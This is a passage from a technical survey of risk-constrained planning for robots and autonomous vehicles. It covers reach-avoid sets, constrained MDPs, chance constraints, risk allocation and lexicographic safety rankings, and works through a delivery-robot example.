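Kolobov and colleagues' rule selects A, and the later criterion selects B. B is plainly better for a company that pays for every trip. Otsubo objects that both rules allow only policies with the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, so a tiny improvement in that probability would justify any cost. He proposes searching among all policies whose probability of failure stays below a chosen limit.

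All of these methods assume that the model's transition probabilities are correct. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone with two routes to its target. Both reach it with probability 1 in the model, so P*(s) does not distinguish between them, but one passes close to some trees, and a single gust that the model leaves out could blow the drone into them. Grover and colleagues therefore measure a policy's breaking point, the smallest number of unmodelled disturbances that lowers its probability of reaching the goal below the required level.

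### Reach-avoid sets for continuous motion

A moving vehicle's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list all its states. Control engineers work with regions of states instead. A reach-avoid set contains the states from which a vehicle can reach a goal region without first entering a forbidden one.

The set of states that can still reach the goal is calculated backwards. The calculation starts with the goal region, adds every permitted state from which some control input leads into that region in one time step, and then repeats this with the enlarged region. For example, a car that must stop before a line and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. The set therefore contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves at least that much room. At 15 metres per second the car needs 22.5 metres, so if it has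 only 20 metres left, it is already outside the set, even though it has not yet reached the line.

Wind, slippery roads and other drivers complicate this. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard theory, treats them as an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance. *From Space to Time* (2025) gives the value that the theory computes:

V(x, t) = min over d, max over u, max over τ of min { l(x(τ)), min over s ≤ τ of g(x(s)) }

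Here u is the vehicle's control and d is the disturbance. The function l is positive inside the goal region, g is positive outside the forbidden region, and τ ranges over the times from t to the deadline. The expression in braces is positive only if the vehicle is in the goal region at time τ and has stayed out of the forbidden region until then. The states with positive V make up the reach-avoid set. Unlike P*(s), membership in this set is yes or no. From any state in it, the vehicle can reach the goal while avoiding the forbidden region under any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

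The usual way to compute V is on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 values per dimension, the braking car needs 10,000 points. A car described by two position coordinates, speed and heading needs 100 million. Two drones, each described by three position and three velocity coordinates, need 10²⁴, far more than any computer can handle. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) extends the theory to more tasks but does not reduce this exponential growth.

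### A car that changes mode only when it can continue

One way around the problem is to simplify the model of the vehicle. In *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues (2020) at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories built a driving system that moves through a sequence of modes, such as following a lane or stopping at a line. Each mode has a goal region, which the system shrinks to the states from which the car can also reach the goal regions of the modes that follow. It therefore starts a lane change only if the car could complete it and still stop at the next line. If the next mode becomes impossible, perhaps because traffic has filled the target lane, the system switches to a backup route. In their tests, this meant that the car stayed in its current lane and stopped at the end.

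A separate calculation finds the states in which the car could no longer avoid hitting the vehicle in front if that vehicle braked fully, and the system keeps out of them. Both calculations use a model with only position, speed and heading, and they trace the edges of each region by applying the most extreme controls, such as full braking. For lane changes, this method may leave out some workable states, so the system can reject a feasible manoeuvre. A second program then plans the path with a more accurate model. Ahn and colleagues bound the difference between the two models in advance and tighten every region by that amount to allow for it.

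In a test, the system controlled one of three car-like robots driving round a figure-of-eight track with two lanes and stop lines. It received randomly chosen requests to change lane, stop or turn. It refused to stop at the line while another robot occupied the space, and it accepted a lane change when there was still room to stop afterwards. Over 600 seconds, the path planner always found a path to the goal it was given, and the robot avoided every obstacle despite delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds between sensing and acting. In simulation, the system made a decision every 0.85 seconds, and none took longer than 0.0079 seconds.

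Ten minutes of driving at up to 0.4 metres per second is only a demonstration, though. With no failures in that time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 an hour, at 95 per cent confidence. The proof that the car keeps going also rests on strong assumptions: that drivers in neighbouring lanes don't cut in without warning, that the car measures other vehicles' positions and speeds without error, and that at least one of the two routes is always open or the navigation system can find another. The last of these assumes that the road network has no dead ends, so the system keeps the goal reachable only where a way through exists.

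### Learning the set instead of computing it

For systems with more dimensions, researchers replace the grid with a neural network. DeepReach, a widely used method from 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled points, and researchers have used it on systems with up to 10 dimensions. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that DeepReach fails on spacecraft docking, where a craft has to reach the port and avoid everything else. Far from the boundary of the set, the equation gives the network almost nothing to learn from, and early errors build up over longer time horizons. The paper adds worked examples from a conventional trajectory planner to the training data. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) handles long horizons by learning one short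 window of time after another.

A learned set is an approximation, so it loses the theory's guarantee. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) measures how often a 10-dimensional simulated drone collides when flying among spheres with no goal to reach. Depending on the setting, between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent of runs ended in a collision with the paper's own method, compared with 0.10 to 13.2 per cent with DeepReach, which was trained separately for each scene. Where obstacles were dense, the paper's method was also more cautious than DeepReach, and recognised only 79 per cent of the reference safe set.

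Assuming the worst disturbance can also make the set uselessly small. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a point on a line whose random disturbance can be up to four times as strong as its control. The point can never reach the target from outside if the disturbance always opposes it at full strength, but under ordinary random noise it has a high chance of success from many positions. They therefore train a network to estimate the probability of reaching the target before the forbidden region. The equation is the one for P*(s) without the maximum, since it evaluates a single given policy. A low value may therefore mean that the policy is poor and a better one could still reach the target. Loops can again give the equation several solutions, so they have to assume that the system always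 ends up in one region or the other.

The researchers compared the probabilistic network with a worst-case method on two simulated systems with 12-dimensional states, a drone overtaking another on the way to a gate and a one-legged hopping robot. For each of 1,000 states, they ran 4,000 trials to check whether the policy succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. At the standard settings, the network wrongly approved fewer failing states than the worst-case method and rejected fewer good ones. It needed far more computing time, about eight and a half hours for the hopping robot compared with six minutes for the worst-case method.

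Fontanari and colleagues then trained a network for the hopping robot on falls alone, with no target. It labelled every state unsafe, including the 23.6 per cent of tested states from which the robot succeeded. A robot that hops indefinitely will eventually fall, so the chance of never falling is a poor predictor of whether it can finish a particular trip.

In another test, the hopping robot switched from a fast policy to a steadier one whenever its predicted chance of success dropped below 99 per cent. At the noise level used in training, it completed 97.2 per cent of trips, compared with 90.8 per cent without the switch. Fontanari and colleagues think the rate probably fell short of 99 per cent because the fast policy took the robot into states unlike those in the training data.

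### Reaching a goal without knowing one's position

So far the vehicle has known its own state. If it doesn't, it may be in the goal region without being able to confirm it, or heading for the forbidden region without any sign of danger. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) sets two requirements for this case. The robot must be in the goal region at some time with at least a stated probability, and it must stay out of the forbidden region throughout a stated period with at least another stated probability. A robot that is too uncertain about its position can guarantee neither, so it has to gather information first, even if that means a detour.

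Vahs and colleagues represent the robot's belief as a cloud of possible positions, called particles. They measure uncertainty by the radius of a ball, centred on the average position, that contains the true position with a probability of, for example, 95 per cent. With 2,000 particles, the ball has to extend to the 1,901st nearest to its centre. The robot counts as having reached its goal when the ball is small enough and lies wholly inside the goal region. In their simplest example, a robot starts somewhere on a line two units long and drifts to the right, with a sensor that responds only near the middle. The sensor responds shortly after four seconds, and the ball's radius shrinks to less than 0.1 units.

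The robot uses three controllers. One steers the average position towards the goal, another adjusts the steering so that the robot also gathers information about where it is, and a safety filter corrects any command that would make entering the forbidden region too likely. The filter has to run fast, while information gathering matters only as often as measurements arrive. Vahs and colleagues argue that planners that handle everything in a single search do badly because they must use the same time step for both. They tested their design in simulation and on a floating platform that locates itself by bumping into walls, and report that it was safer and completed more tasks than existing single-search planners. The stated probabilities depend on the particles being independent samples of the robot's true belief, which Vahs and colleagues acknowledge does not hold when there are only a few particles.

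## Setting a limit on risk and planning within it

Once a planner can estimate each option's risk and its chance of reaching the goal, it needs a rule that combines the two. The most direct rule is a risk limit. The planner discards every option above the limit and takes the best remaining one for the mission. If the delivery robot's planner is given a limit of 0.005 on the probability of harm, it discards the short route and takes the long one, which has the highest probability of reaching the goal among the remaining three, at 0.95.

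With four options, a reader can find the answer in the table. But a real trip involves thousands of decisions, and the risk a robot takes at one crossing reduces the risk it may take at the next.

### Limiting expected harm or the chance of harm

A constrained MDP is an MDP that keeps a second running total. Each action a in state s has a mission reward r(s, a) and an expected harm h(s, a), and the problem is to

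maximise E[ Σ r(s, a) ] subject to E[ Σ h(s, a) ] ≤ Δ

where the sums run over the whole trip and Δ is the risk limit. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the first total is the goal probability. A chance constraint limits a probability instead: P(harm at any point in the trip) ≤ Δ.

A limit on expected harm and a chance constraint differ when harm can vary in size. A 1 per cent chance of injuring ten people is 0.1 expected injuries, so it breaks a limit of 0.01 on expected injuries but meets a chance constraint of 0.01. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) prefer chance constraints because, they argue, a constrained MDP limits only an average, which does not guarantee a limit on the probability of harm. This objection does not apply if the model counts injury events and ends the trip at the first one,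 because the count is then either 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of harm.

A designer can also limit a proxy for harm. In *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bernhard (2022) says that a car driving in dense traffic can't compute a meaningful collision risk quickly enough. He instead limits the percentage of time the car violates its safety envelope, the space it would need to avoid a crash if others behaved badly. He got the idea from human drivers, who regularly violate such envelopes in slow, crowded traffic. He restricts the method to speeds below 50 kilometres per hour, where crashes are less severe. Envelope violations are common enough to estimate by simulation, but limiting them protects people only to the extent that it makes collisions rarer or milder.

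### Linear programming over visit frequencies

The standard way to solve a constrained MDP is to stop thinking about which action to take and count visits. Write y(s, a) for the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s during a trip. These counts have to be consistent, because the robot can leave a state only as often as it arrives there:

Σ over a of y(s′, a) = start(s′) + Σ over s, a of T(s, a, s′) · y(s, a)

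Here start(s′) is 1 for the state where the trip begins and 0 for the others, and the equation holds for every state in which the trip continues. The mission value is Σ r(s, a) · y(s, a), and the risk limit is Σ h(s, a) · y(s, a) ≤ Δ. Each expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves even when it has very many unknowns. The method assumes that every trip ends, since otherwise the counts could be infinite. The counts define a policy in which the robot in state s takes action a with probability y(s, a) divided by the total count for that state.

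The delivery robot makes one choice, so its counts are four fractions that add up to one. Suppose it takes the short route on a fraction p of trips and the long route on the rest. The probability of harm is 0.02p + 0.002(1 − p), which reaches the limit of 0.005 when p is one sixth. The probability of reaching the goal is then 0.97/6 + 0.95 × 5/6 = 0.9533, slightly higher than the 0.95 from the long route alone. No other mixture within the limit does as well. For example, combining the short route with waiting gives 0.946.

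The optimal policy for a constrained MDP is often a mixture like this one, because the risk of a single option rarely equals the limit exactly. With one risk limit, though, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and between only two actions there. Dolgov and Durfee showed in 2005 that a designer can avoid randomising by adding yes-or-no variables to the programme, but this makes the problem much harder to solve.

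### A price on risk

Another method replaces the limit with a penalty for harm. The planner maximises the probability of reaching the goal minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. In the delivery example, λ is the number of deliveries that the robot would give up to prevent one injury. The planner chooses the short route when λ is below 1.11, the long route when it is between 1.11 and 10, waiting in the shelter when it is between 10 and 1,880, and stopping for good when it is above 1,880. The computer raises λ while the resulting policy is over the limit and lowers it while the policy is under.

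No penalty on harm makes the robot choose a harm of exactly 0.005. With a penalty just below 1.11 the harm is 0.02, and with one just above it the harm is 0.002. At 1.11 the two routes tie, and the optimal mixture combines them. A company that adopts the mixture therefore accepts one more injury for every 1.11 extra deliveries, even if nobody there wrote down that figure.

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) adjusts the penalty on risk, λ, while a simulated warehouse robot works. The robot can drive through a zone where people pick goods or take a longer way round. Each stretch of the route has a weight of distance plus λ times −log(1 − p), where p is the chance of touching someone there. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances of avoiding contact on each stretch, so an ordinary shortest-path program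 can account for the chance of completing the route without contact. A contact raises λ by a step times (1 − Δ), where Δ is the risk limit, and a trip without contact lowers it by the same step times Δ. With a limit of 0.1, one contact offsets nine clean trips, and λ settles roughly where one trip in ten ends in contact.

Without a limit, the robot touched someone on 30.7 per cent of trips. With a limit of 30 per cent the rate was 26.8 per cent, and with a limit of 2 per cent it was 1.1 per cent, while the average cost of a trip rose from 22.41 to 33.99. At intermediate limits the robot alternated between routes, with a cost of 25.49 compared with 29.35 for the best single route within the limit. No single route had a contact rate near 15 per cent, so a robot confined to one route had to use a much longer one. Arief and colleagues point out that the limit held only on average, so the rate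 in individual simulated warehouses could exceed it. The penalty for contact also rises only after a contact, so a robot that will work around real people has to learn it in simulation.

### Whether the robot should draw lots

The case for mixing routes is that injuries add up the same way whichever trips cause them. If society tolerates five injuries in 1,000 trips, the mixture meets that standard. Mixing routes is also hard to distinguish from ordinary dispatching, in which a company sends some vehicles one way and some another.

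The mixture's gain is small relative to the added harm, though. Over 1,000 trips, it delivers 3.3 more parcels than the long route alone and injures three more people. One trip in six carries four times the permitted risk, and people on the busy street bear that risk because of a random draw, not because of anything about the trip. After an accident, the operator would have to explain that it used a random draw to send the robot down a street it knew to be over the limit.

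Choosing at random between a short route that exceeds the risk limit and a safer one can comply if the limit applies to the policy before the draw, but the short route is never allowed if the limit applies to each action after the draw. Applying the limit to each action is easier to defend when the people at risk have not agreed to the risk. Randomising is more reasonable when the limit covers something like wear on the operator's own vehicles. Even then, an operator with risk allowance to spare would do better to save the short route for cases such as urgent medicine deliveries or hours when the street is quiet than to choose at random.

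### What happens when the price is fixed

Many planners use a fixed penalty for harm instead of adjusting it, so the resulting risk depends on the surroundings. Ono and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle that had to cross a square containing one obstacle, which they placed at random 100 times.

| Penalty for being in the obstacle | Average path length | Lowest P(failure) | Average P(failure) | Highest P(failure) |
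|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.57 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 12.2% |

At a penalty of 1, driving through the obstacle scored better than going around it, so the vehicle always drove through. At 10, it went around in some layouts and through in others. Even at 100, the risk varied more than tenfold between layouts, so an engineer who tuned the penalty on one layout could badly misjudge the risk in another.

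*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) also uses a fixed weight, for a rover among obstacles whose edges are uncertain. One program finds a route by growing a tree of random movements that the rover can make. Another then smooths the route and reduces its risk, but it cannot move the route to the other side of an obstacle. When the route-finding program ignored risk, it sent the rover between two dangerous areas, with a risk score of 0.94. Smoothing lowered the score to 0.29, a reduction of about 69 per cent. When the route-finding program also accounted for risk, it chose a different route, and the score after smoothing was 0.006. This appears to be the source of the second reduction Kelkar and colleagues report, about 97 per cent.

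The safer route took no more control effort than the other (18.4 units against 18.6), so a planner that considers risk only after choosing a route can miss a large improvement in safety that takes almost no extra effort. But both figures come from a single scenario. The score combines values for points along the route, each based on that point's distance from the obstacles. It is not a collision probability, and calculating it at more points along the same route would raise it. The method also sets no limit on the score, so an operator who wanted it below 0.01 would have to find the right weight by trial and error.

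### Discarding branches that exceed the limit

A planner can also build a plan as a tree of actions and outcomes and abandon parts of it early. Let ρ(s) be the probability of harm from state s to the end of the trip. If action a causes harm immediately with probability h, then

ρ(s) = h + (1 − h) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · ρ(s′)

where T now gives the probabilities of the next states when no harm occurs. The search doesn't yet know ρ for states it has not explored, so it uses a figure that is certainly not too high, such as zero. If the risk of the whole plan is over the limit even with these optimistic figures, no way of completing the plan can bring it back under, and the search drops it. With a limit of 0.005, the delivery robot can reject any plan that starts by crossing a main road at a risk of 0.006, whatever comes afterwards. A crossing at 0.003 leaves about 0.002 for the rest of the trip.

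The planner has to weight each outcome by its probability. A state with a risk of 0.02 may be acceptable if the robot ends up there on only one trip in ten, since it then adds 0.002 to the total risk. RAO*, an algorithm that Santana, Thiébaux and Williams published in 2016, applies this kind of search to a robot that is unsure of its state. According to Arief and colleagues, it keeps optimistic estimates of both mission value and risk and returns the best policy that satisfies the chance constraint.

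### Dividing a trip's limit among its steps

For a vehicle in continuous motion, the probability of a failure somewhere on the trip is hard to calculate, because an error at one moment carries over to the next. Planners get round this with the sum bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(failure at step 1 or 2 or … or N) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step N)

If the risk at each step i stays within its allowance δᵢ and the allowances add up to no more than Δ, the whole trip meets the limit, whether or not the failures are independent. Splitting a limit of 0.01 equally over ten steps gives each an allowance of 0.001. If the failures are independent and every step uses its full allowance, the true risk of the trip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996, which is almost the whole limit. The sum of the allowances overestimates the risk most when all ten failures always happen together, perhaps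 because one bad sensor reading puts the robot off course for the entire trip. The true risk is then 0.001, a tenth of the limit.

An equal split usually wastes more by giving allowance to steps that don't need it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a robot's sideways position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. To keep the chance of touching a wall below 0.001, its planned path has to stay 31 centimetres away. Nine of the ten steps cross an open square, but one runs along a passage where the path can be no more than 25 centimetres from the wall, so the robot can't use the passage under the equal split. If the planner cuts the allowance in the square to 0.0001 per step, the passage can have 0.0091, and the total is still 0.01. The margin in the passage shrinks to 24 centimetres, so the robot fits. The margin in the square grows to 37 centimetres,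 but there is plenty of room there.

Ono and Williams introduced this method in 2008 and called it risk allocation. Ono and colleagues compare it to a racing driver who cuts close to the wall at a corner, where that saves time, and keeps well away from it on the straight.

### The p-Sulu Planner

The p-Sulu Planner, built by Ono and colleagues, uses risk allocation to plan a whole mission with a schedule. In their example, a small automated aircraft takes a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts and spends five to ten minutes over a scenic area on the way. The passenger limits the chance of failing to complete the itinerary to below 1 per cent, and the chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm to below 0.0001 per cent. Separate limits let the passenger accept a higher risk of missing the view than of flying into a storm.

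The planner models the vehicle as a linear system with normally distributed errors, so it can convert any allowance into a safety margin, as in the passage example. It then adjusts the path and the allowances together. In open space this problem is convex, so any local optimum is also the best solution overall. Each obstacle adds a choice of which side to pass on, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of obstacles.

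In one test, a simulated vehicle had to get past a randomly placed obstacle in ten steps, with the chance of failure limited to 1 per cent. Ono and colleagues compared optimised allowances with an equal split and with particle control, a method that simulates 100 random futures and looks for a path that fails in fewer than 1 per cent of them. The table gives averages over 100 obstacle positions.

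| Method | Computing time | Actual P(failure) | Cost of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised allowances | 54.8 s | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Equal split | 0.42 s | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| Particle control | 41.7 s | 12.4% | 0.635 |

The equal split used only about a fiftieth of the permitted risk, and its paths scored 9 per cent worse on the quantity being minimised. But it was 130 times faster, which may matter more for a vehicle that has to replan as it moves. Particle control's paths scored best because their risk was twelve times the limit. The optimiser chose paths that narrowly avoided failure in the 100 futures it was given but failed in many others. Using 300 futures took more than an hour for one obstacle position.

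In another test, Ono and colleagues set limits of 10, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent on the chance of hitting obstacles. Ten million simulated runs of each plan gave failure rates of 9.53, 0.0964 and 0.00095 per cent. An earlier version of the planner, which ignored uncertainty, left no margin, and its path hit an obstacle in 94.1 per cent of runs. Because the simulation used the same error distribution as the planner, these results confirm the mathematics but don't test whether the model is accurate. The planner also checks the vehicle's position only at each time step, and one of its paths cuts across an obstacle between two steps.

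### A fresh limit at every replan

Most robots replan continually, and a risk limit that holds for each plan does not hold for the whole trip. Enwerem and colleagues, who simulate a robot arm putting objects into a slot, apply the sum bound to repeated planning. If each plan is safe with probability at least 0.90, then T plans in a row are all safe with probability at least 1 − 0.1T. After nine plans the guaranteed probability has fallen to 10 per cent, and from the tenth plan on the bound guarantees nothing. The arm is meant to replan every 50 milliseconds, so the guarantee lasts less than half a second.

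Part of the problem is double counting. Each plan looks twelve steps ahead, so the same moment appears in many successive plans and the bound adds its risk each time. A stricter limit per plan would help in theory, but the controller can't measure risks small enough to enforce it. Keeping a one-minute task within a total of 1 per cent would require a limit of about one in 120,000 for each of its 1,200 plans, and the controller tests each candidate movement against only 16 possible slot positions. A robot can avoid the double counting by counting only the risk of the step it is about to take and subtracting that from what is left of the trip's limit, but it may then use up the limit before it arrives.

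### Margins from data when the model is wrong

The p-Sulu Planner's margins are reliable only if its error distribution is accurate. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) instead set the margin from measured errors. They generate 100 practice problems with random obstacles, starts and goals, make several plans for each with an imperfect model of the vehicle, and run those plans on the true system. For each problem, they record the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. To get a 90 per cent guarantee, they use the 91st smallest of the 100 distances as the margin. Any ordinary planner can then find a path, as long as it enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that margin.

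The guarantee is an average over planning problems. A guarantee that nine out of ten new problems of the same kind end safely at the goal holds even if the vehicle always succeeds in open ground and fails half the time in the cluttered fifth of cases, so it offers little reassurance to someone who lives beside a cluttered site. The guarantee also combines collisions and missed goals into a single failure rate, so it doesn't limit harm separately. Lower failure rates require more practice problems. A guarantee of at most one failure in 100,000 would need at least 99,999, because with fewer the formula gives an infinite margin.

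Natraj and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a flat model of a four-propeller drone (quadrotor). The tests included random disturbances and used a learned model of the drone's motion. As they raised the guarantee from 30 to 90 per cent, the share of plans that ended safely at the goal rose from about 80 to 100 per cent. Without the margin, about 55 per cent of the same planner's plans did so. These figures cover only the problems for which the planner found a plan, and it found fewer plans as the guarantee became stricter.

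### When no plan meets the limit

That drop illustrates that any strict limit may rule out every plan. If the delivery robot's limit were 0.0004, all four options would break it, including stopping for good, which has a risk of 0.0005. A limit can also become impossible to meet partway through a trip, for example when a road closes or fog shortens the sensors' range. The planner may also be unable to determine whether a plan that meets the limit exists. The one that Natraj and colleagues used searches at random and stops after a fixed number of attempts, so a failed search doesn't prove that no such plan exists.

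Some planners avoid the difficulty by penalizing paths that break the limit instead of ruling them out. Kelkar and colleagues do this with the required distance from obstacles, and Enwerem and colleagues with their safety constraint. The planner then always returns a plan, but it is again trading risk against progress, so the plan may exceed the limit. The system has to check this separately before following the plan, and use its fallback if the plan fails the check.

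### Risk below the limit

A limit also does not reward the planner for reducing risk below it. If the delivery robot's limit were 0.02, it would take the short route to gain two percentage points of goal probability, although the long route is ten times safer. A good optimiser makes this worse because it uses spare risk allowance to make more progress. With a limit of 10 per cent, the p-Sulu Planner's path had a risk of 9.53 per cent. Even if an engineer intends the limit as a ceiling for rare cases, the vehicle is likely to operate close to it.

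Sometimes a slightly worse route would be much safer. In a simulated room, Ono and colleagues gave the vehicle a choice between a narrow gap and a detour, and scored each route so that lower was better. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, the vehicle took the gap, which scored 1.21. With a limit of 1 per cent it took the detour, which scored 3.64, and with 0.1 per cent it took a slightly wider detour, which scored 3.84. Reducing the permitted risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent therefore raised the score by only about 5 per cent, but a planner with a limit of 1 per cent would never look for the safer route.

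Eastwood and colleagues designed their planner to keep looking for safer plans even below the limit. It grows a tree of possible actions by simulation and uses separate risk models to identify and remove those that are too dangerous. It also tries to minimise risk, along with other quantities such as time. It produces a set of acceptable plans, none of which is better than another on every measure.

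The planner then picks one of them using a principle from British safety practice, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing risk until the next reduction would require a sacrifice grossly out of proportion to its benefit. With a limit of 0.005, the delivery robot has three acceptable plans: the long route, waiting in the shelter and stopping for good. Waiting loses ten deliveries and 250 hours of robot time for each injury prevented. Few operators could argue that this is grossly out of proportion, so the robot should wait, whereas under the limit alone it would have taken the long route. Stopping for good loses 1,880 deliveries for each injury prevented, so an operator has a much stronger case for refusing to do it.

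The principle again raises the question of how much an injury is worth, which a limit seemed to settle. A rough answer is enough, because the operator may reject the safer plan only if its cost far exceeds its benefit. Designers must still define "grossly" as a number before the robot sets out.

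## Ranking safety strictly above the mission

Comparing deliveries lost with injuries prevented puts a price on an injury, and many people would rather not set one. Ranking safety above everything else seems to avoid the question. The robot compares its options by harm and considers the mission only to break ties. This is a lexicographic ordering, named after the way dictionaries sort words, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first. If h is an option's probability of harm and g its probability of reaching the goal, option A ranks above option B when

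h(A) < h(B), or h(A) = h(B) and g(A) > g(B).

Time or energy can break any remaining ties.

Under this rule the delivery robot stops for good, because stopping has the lowest harm in the table, at 0.0005. It would still stop if waiting in the shelter had a harm of 0.000501 and delivered every parcel. The mission would rarely influence the choice in other systems too, because a moving machine usually carries slightly more risk than a parked one, and two risks estimated from sensor data almost never tie exactly.

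### Counting small risks as equal

The usual fix is to ignore differences in harm below a threshold τ. The robot replaces each harm value h with max(h, τ) and then applies the same ordering. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) defines this for any number of objectives, where each one except the last has a threshold beyond which further improvement brings no benefit.

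| Threshold on harm | Options that count as equally safe | Choice | P(goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Long route, waiting, stopping | Long route | 0.95 |
| 0.0015 | Waiting, stopping | Wait in the shelter | 0.94 |
| 0.0007 | Stopping | Stop for good | 0 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.005 to 0.0015 delays the parcel by 15 minutes and loses one delivery in 100. Tightening it further to 0.0007 prevents all deliveries. The cutoff is 0.001, the harm of the safest option that can still deliver the parcel. A designer can find this cutoff only by examining the options the robot will have.

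So far the threshold gives the same choices as a risk limit, but the two differ when every option is too dangerous. A limit of 0.0004 leaves the planner with no acceptable plan, while a threshold of 0.0004 still lets the robot rank the four options by harm, because all of them are above it. The robot chooses the least harmful option, which is to stop for good. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) uses thresholds in a similar way, with lower-priority rules used to choose among the policies that satisfy the safety rules.

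A designer can also set a slack, which is how much worse than the best achievable value an objective may be. Tercan and Prabhu compare needing to arrive within 30 minutes, a threshold, with needing to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible time, a slack. If the delivery robot may accept up to twice the lowest available harm, it waits in the shelter and then goes, at a harm of 0.001. If a storm makes every option ten times as dangerous, the lowest harm rises to 0.005 and the limit to 0.01, so the robot still waits and then goes. With a threshold of 0.0015, it would stop. A proportional slack keeps the robot working in bad conditions but sets no upper limit on the risk.

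### How a weighted sum differs

The main alternative is to add everything up. Suppose the robot picks the option with the lowest value of

minutes + K × P(harm) + 100 × (1 − P(goal)).

A lost parcel then counts as 100 minutes and an injury as K minutes. The short route scores 13 + 0.02K, the long route 30 + 0.002K, waiting 46 + 0.001K and stopping 100 + 0.0005K. The robot switches from the short route to the long one when K passes about 944 (about 16 hours of robot time), to waiting at 16,000 (about 11 days) and to stopping at 108,000 (75 days).

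Raising K moves the robot through the options in the same order as tightening the threshold, but the two methods can lead to different choices when circumstances change. With K at 2,000, the robot takes the long route, which scores 34. If the shelter closes and roadworks add 20 minutes to the long route, its score rises to 54. The short route scores 53, so the robot now takes it and accepts ten times the harm. With a threshold of 0.005, the robot would keep to the long route even if the roadworks added ten hours, though few customers would want to wait that long.

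A weighted sum can also make some reasonable options impossible to choose. Suppose a middle route takes 21 minutes, with a harm of 0.01 and a goal probability of 0.96. It scores 25 + 0.01K. It needs K above 1,200 to beat the short route and below 625 to beat the long route, so no value of K selects it, although a threshold of 0.01 does. Tercan and Prabhu list missing such options as a general drawback of weighted sums, along with the difficulty of choosing weights for quantities as different as money, time and carbon emissions.

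### How large a penalty has to be

A large enough K makes the weighted sum agree with the strict ranking. In the delivery table, any K above 108,000 is enough. Kolobov and colleagues prove a similar result for dead ends. Each problem of the kind they study has a finite penalty above which the best policies are exactly those that first maximise the probability of reaching the goal and then minimise cost.

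The required penalty K depends on how close the options are. If one option costs c more than another but lowers the probability of the bad outcome by δ, K must exceed c/δ before the robot prefers it. Suppose the delivery robot could cut its probability of harm from 0.0005 to 0.000499 by spending five minutes parking further from the kerb. It should do so under the strict ranking, but under the weighted sum only if K exceeds five million. A problem with finitely many states and actions has a smallest gap between its policies, so some finite penalty is always enough, but finding that gap can take as much work as solving the problem.

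Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty in advance, though they say it is usually easy to guess by inspecting the problem. A penalty of 500 gave the right policy on all their benchmarks. A safe weight can be calculated when every number in the problem is known. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calculates one for a linear programme with a long list of ranked objectives, and shows that the single weighted objective has exactly the same solutions as the ranking. A robot that learns its probabilities from experience does not have all these numbers at the start.

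### Solving for one objective at a time

A planner can avoid weights by solving for the objectives in order of priority. Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, do this in two stages. To put safety first, the planner finds the highest probability of staying safe from each state. It then removes every action that lowers this probability and looks for the best mission policy among the actions that remain. Existing software can do both stages.

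Some trips end in an accident however well the robot chooses, so an average over all trips in the second stage would mix those with the successful ones. The average time to reach a target is also infinite if some trips never arrive. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues therefore use a conditional expectation, the average over only the trips that stay safe or reach the target.

Suppose an action leads to a quiet street or a busy one with equal probability (the numbers are invented). The robot stays safe with probability 0.9 on the quiet street, where the trip takes 10 minutes, and 0.5 on the busy one, where it takes 40. The average over all trips is 25 minutes. The robot takes the quiet street and stays safe with probability 0.45, and its overall chance of staying safe is 0.7, so 64 per cent of the safe trips use the quiet street. The average over safe trips is therefore 20.7 minutes. To calculate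 this average correctly, the computer adjusts the transition probabilities as Kolobov and colleagues do, but uses the probability of staying safe in place of the goal probability.

Putting the goal first brings back the problem of loops, because the first stage does not remove an action such as waiting at the junction. The second stage does, since a policy that loops for ever has an infinite expected length. Putting safety first avoids this problem because a robot that circles among safe states is still safe. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that any combination of the remaining actions keeps the highest possible probability of safety.

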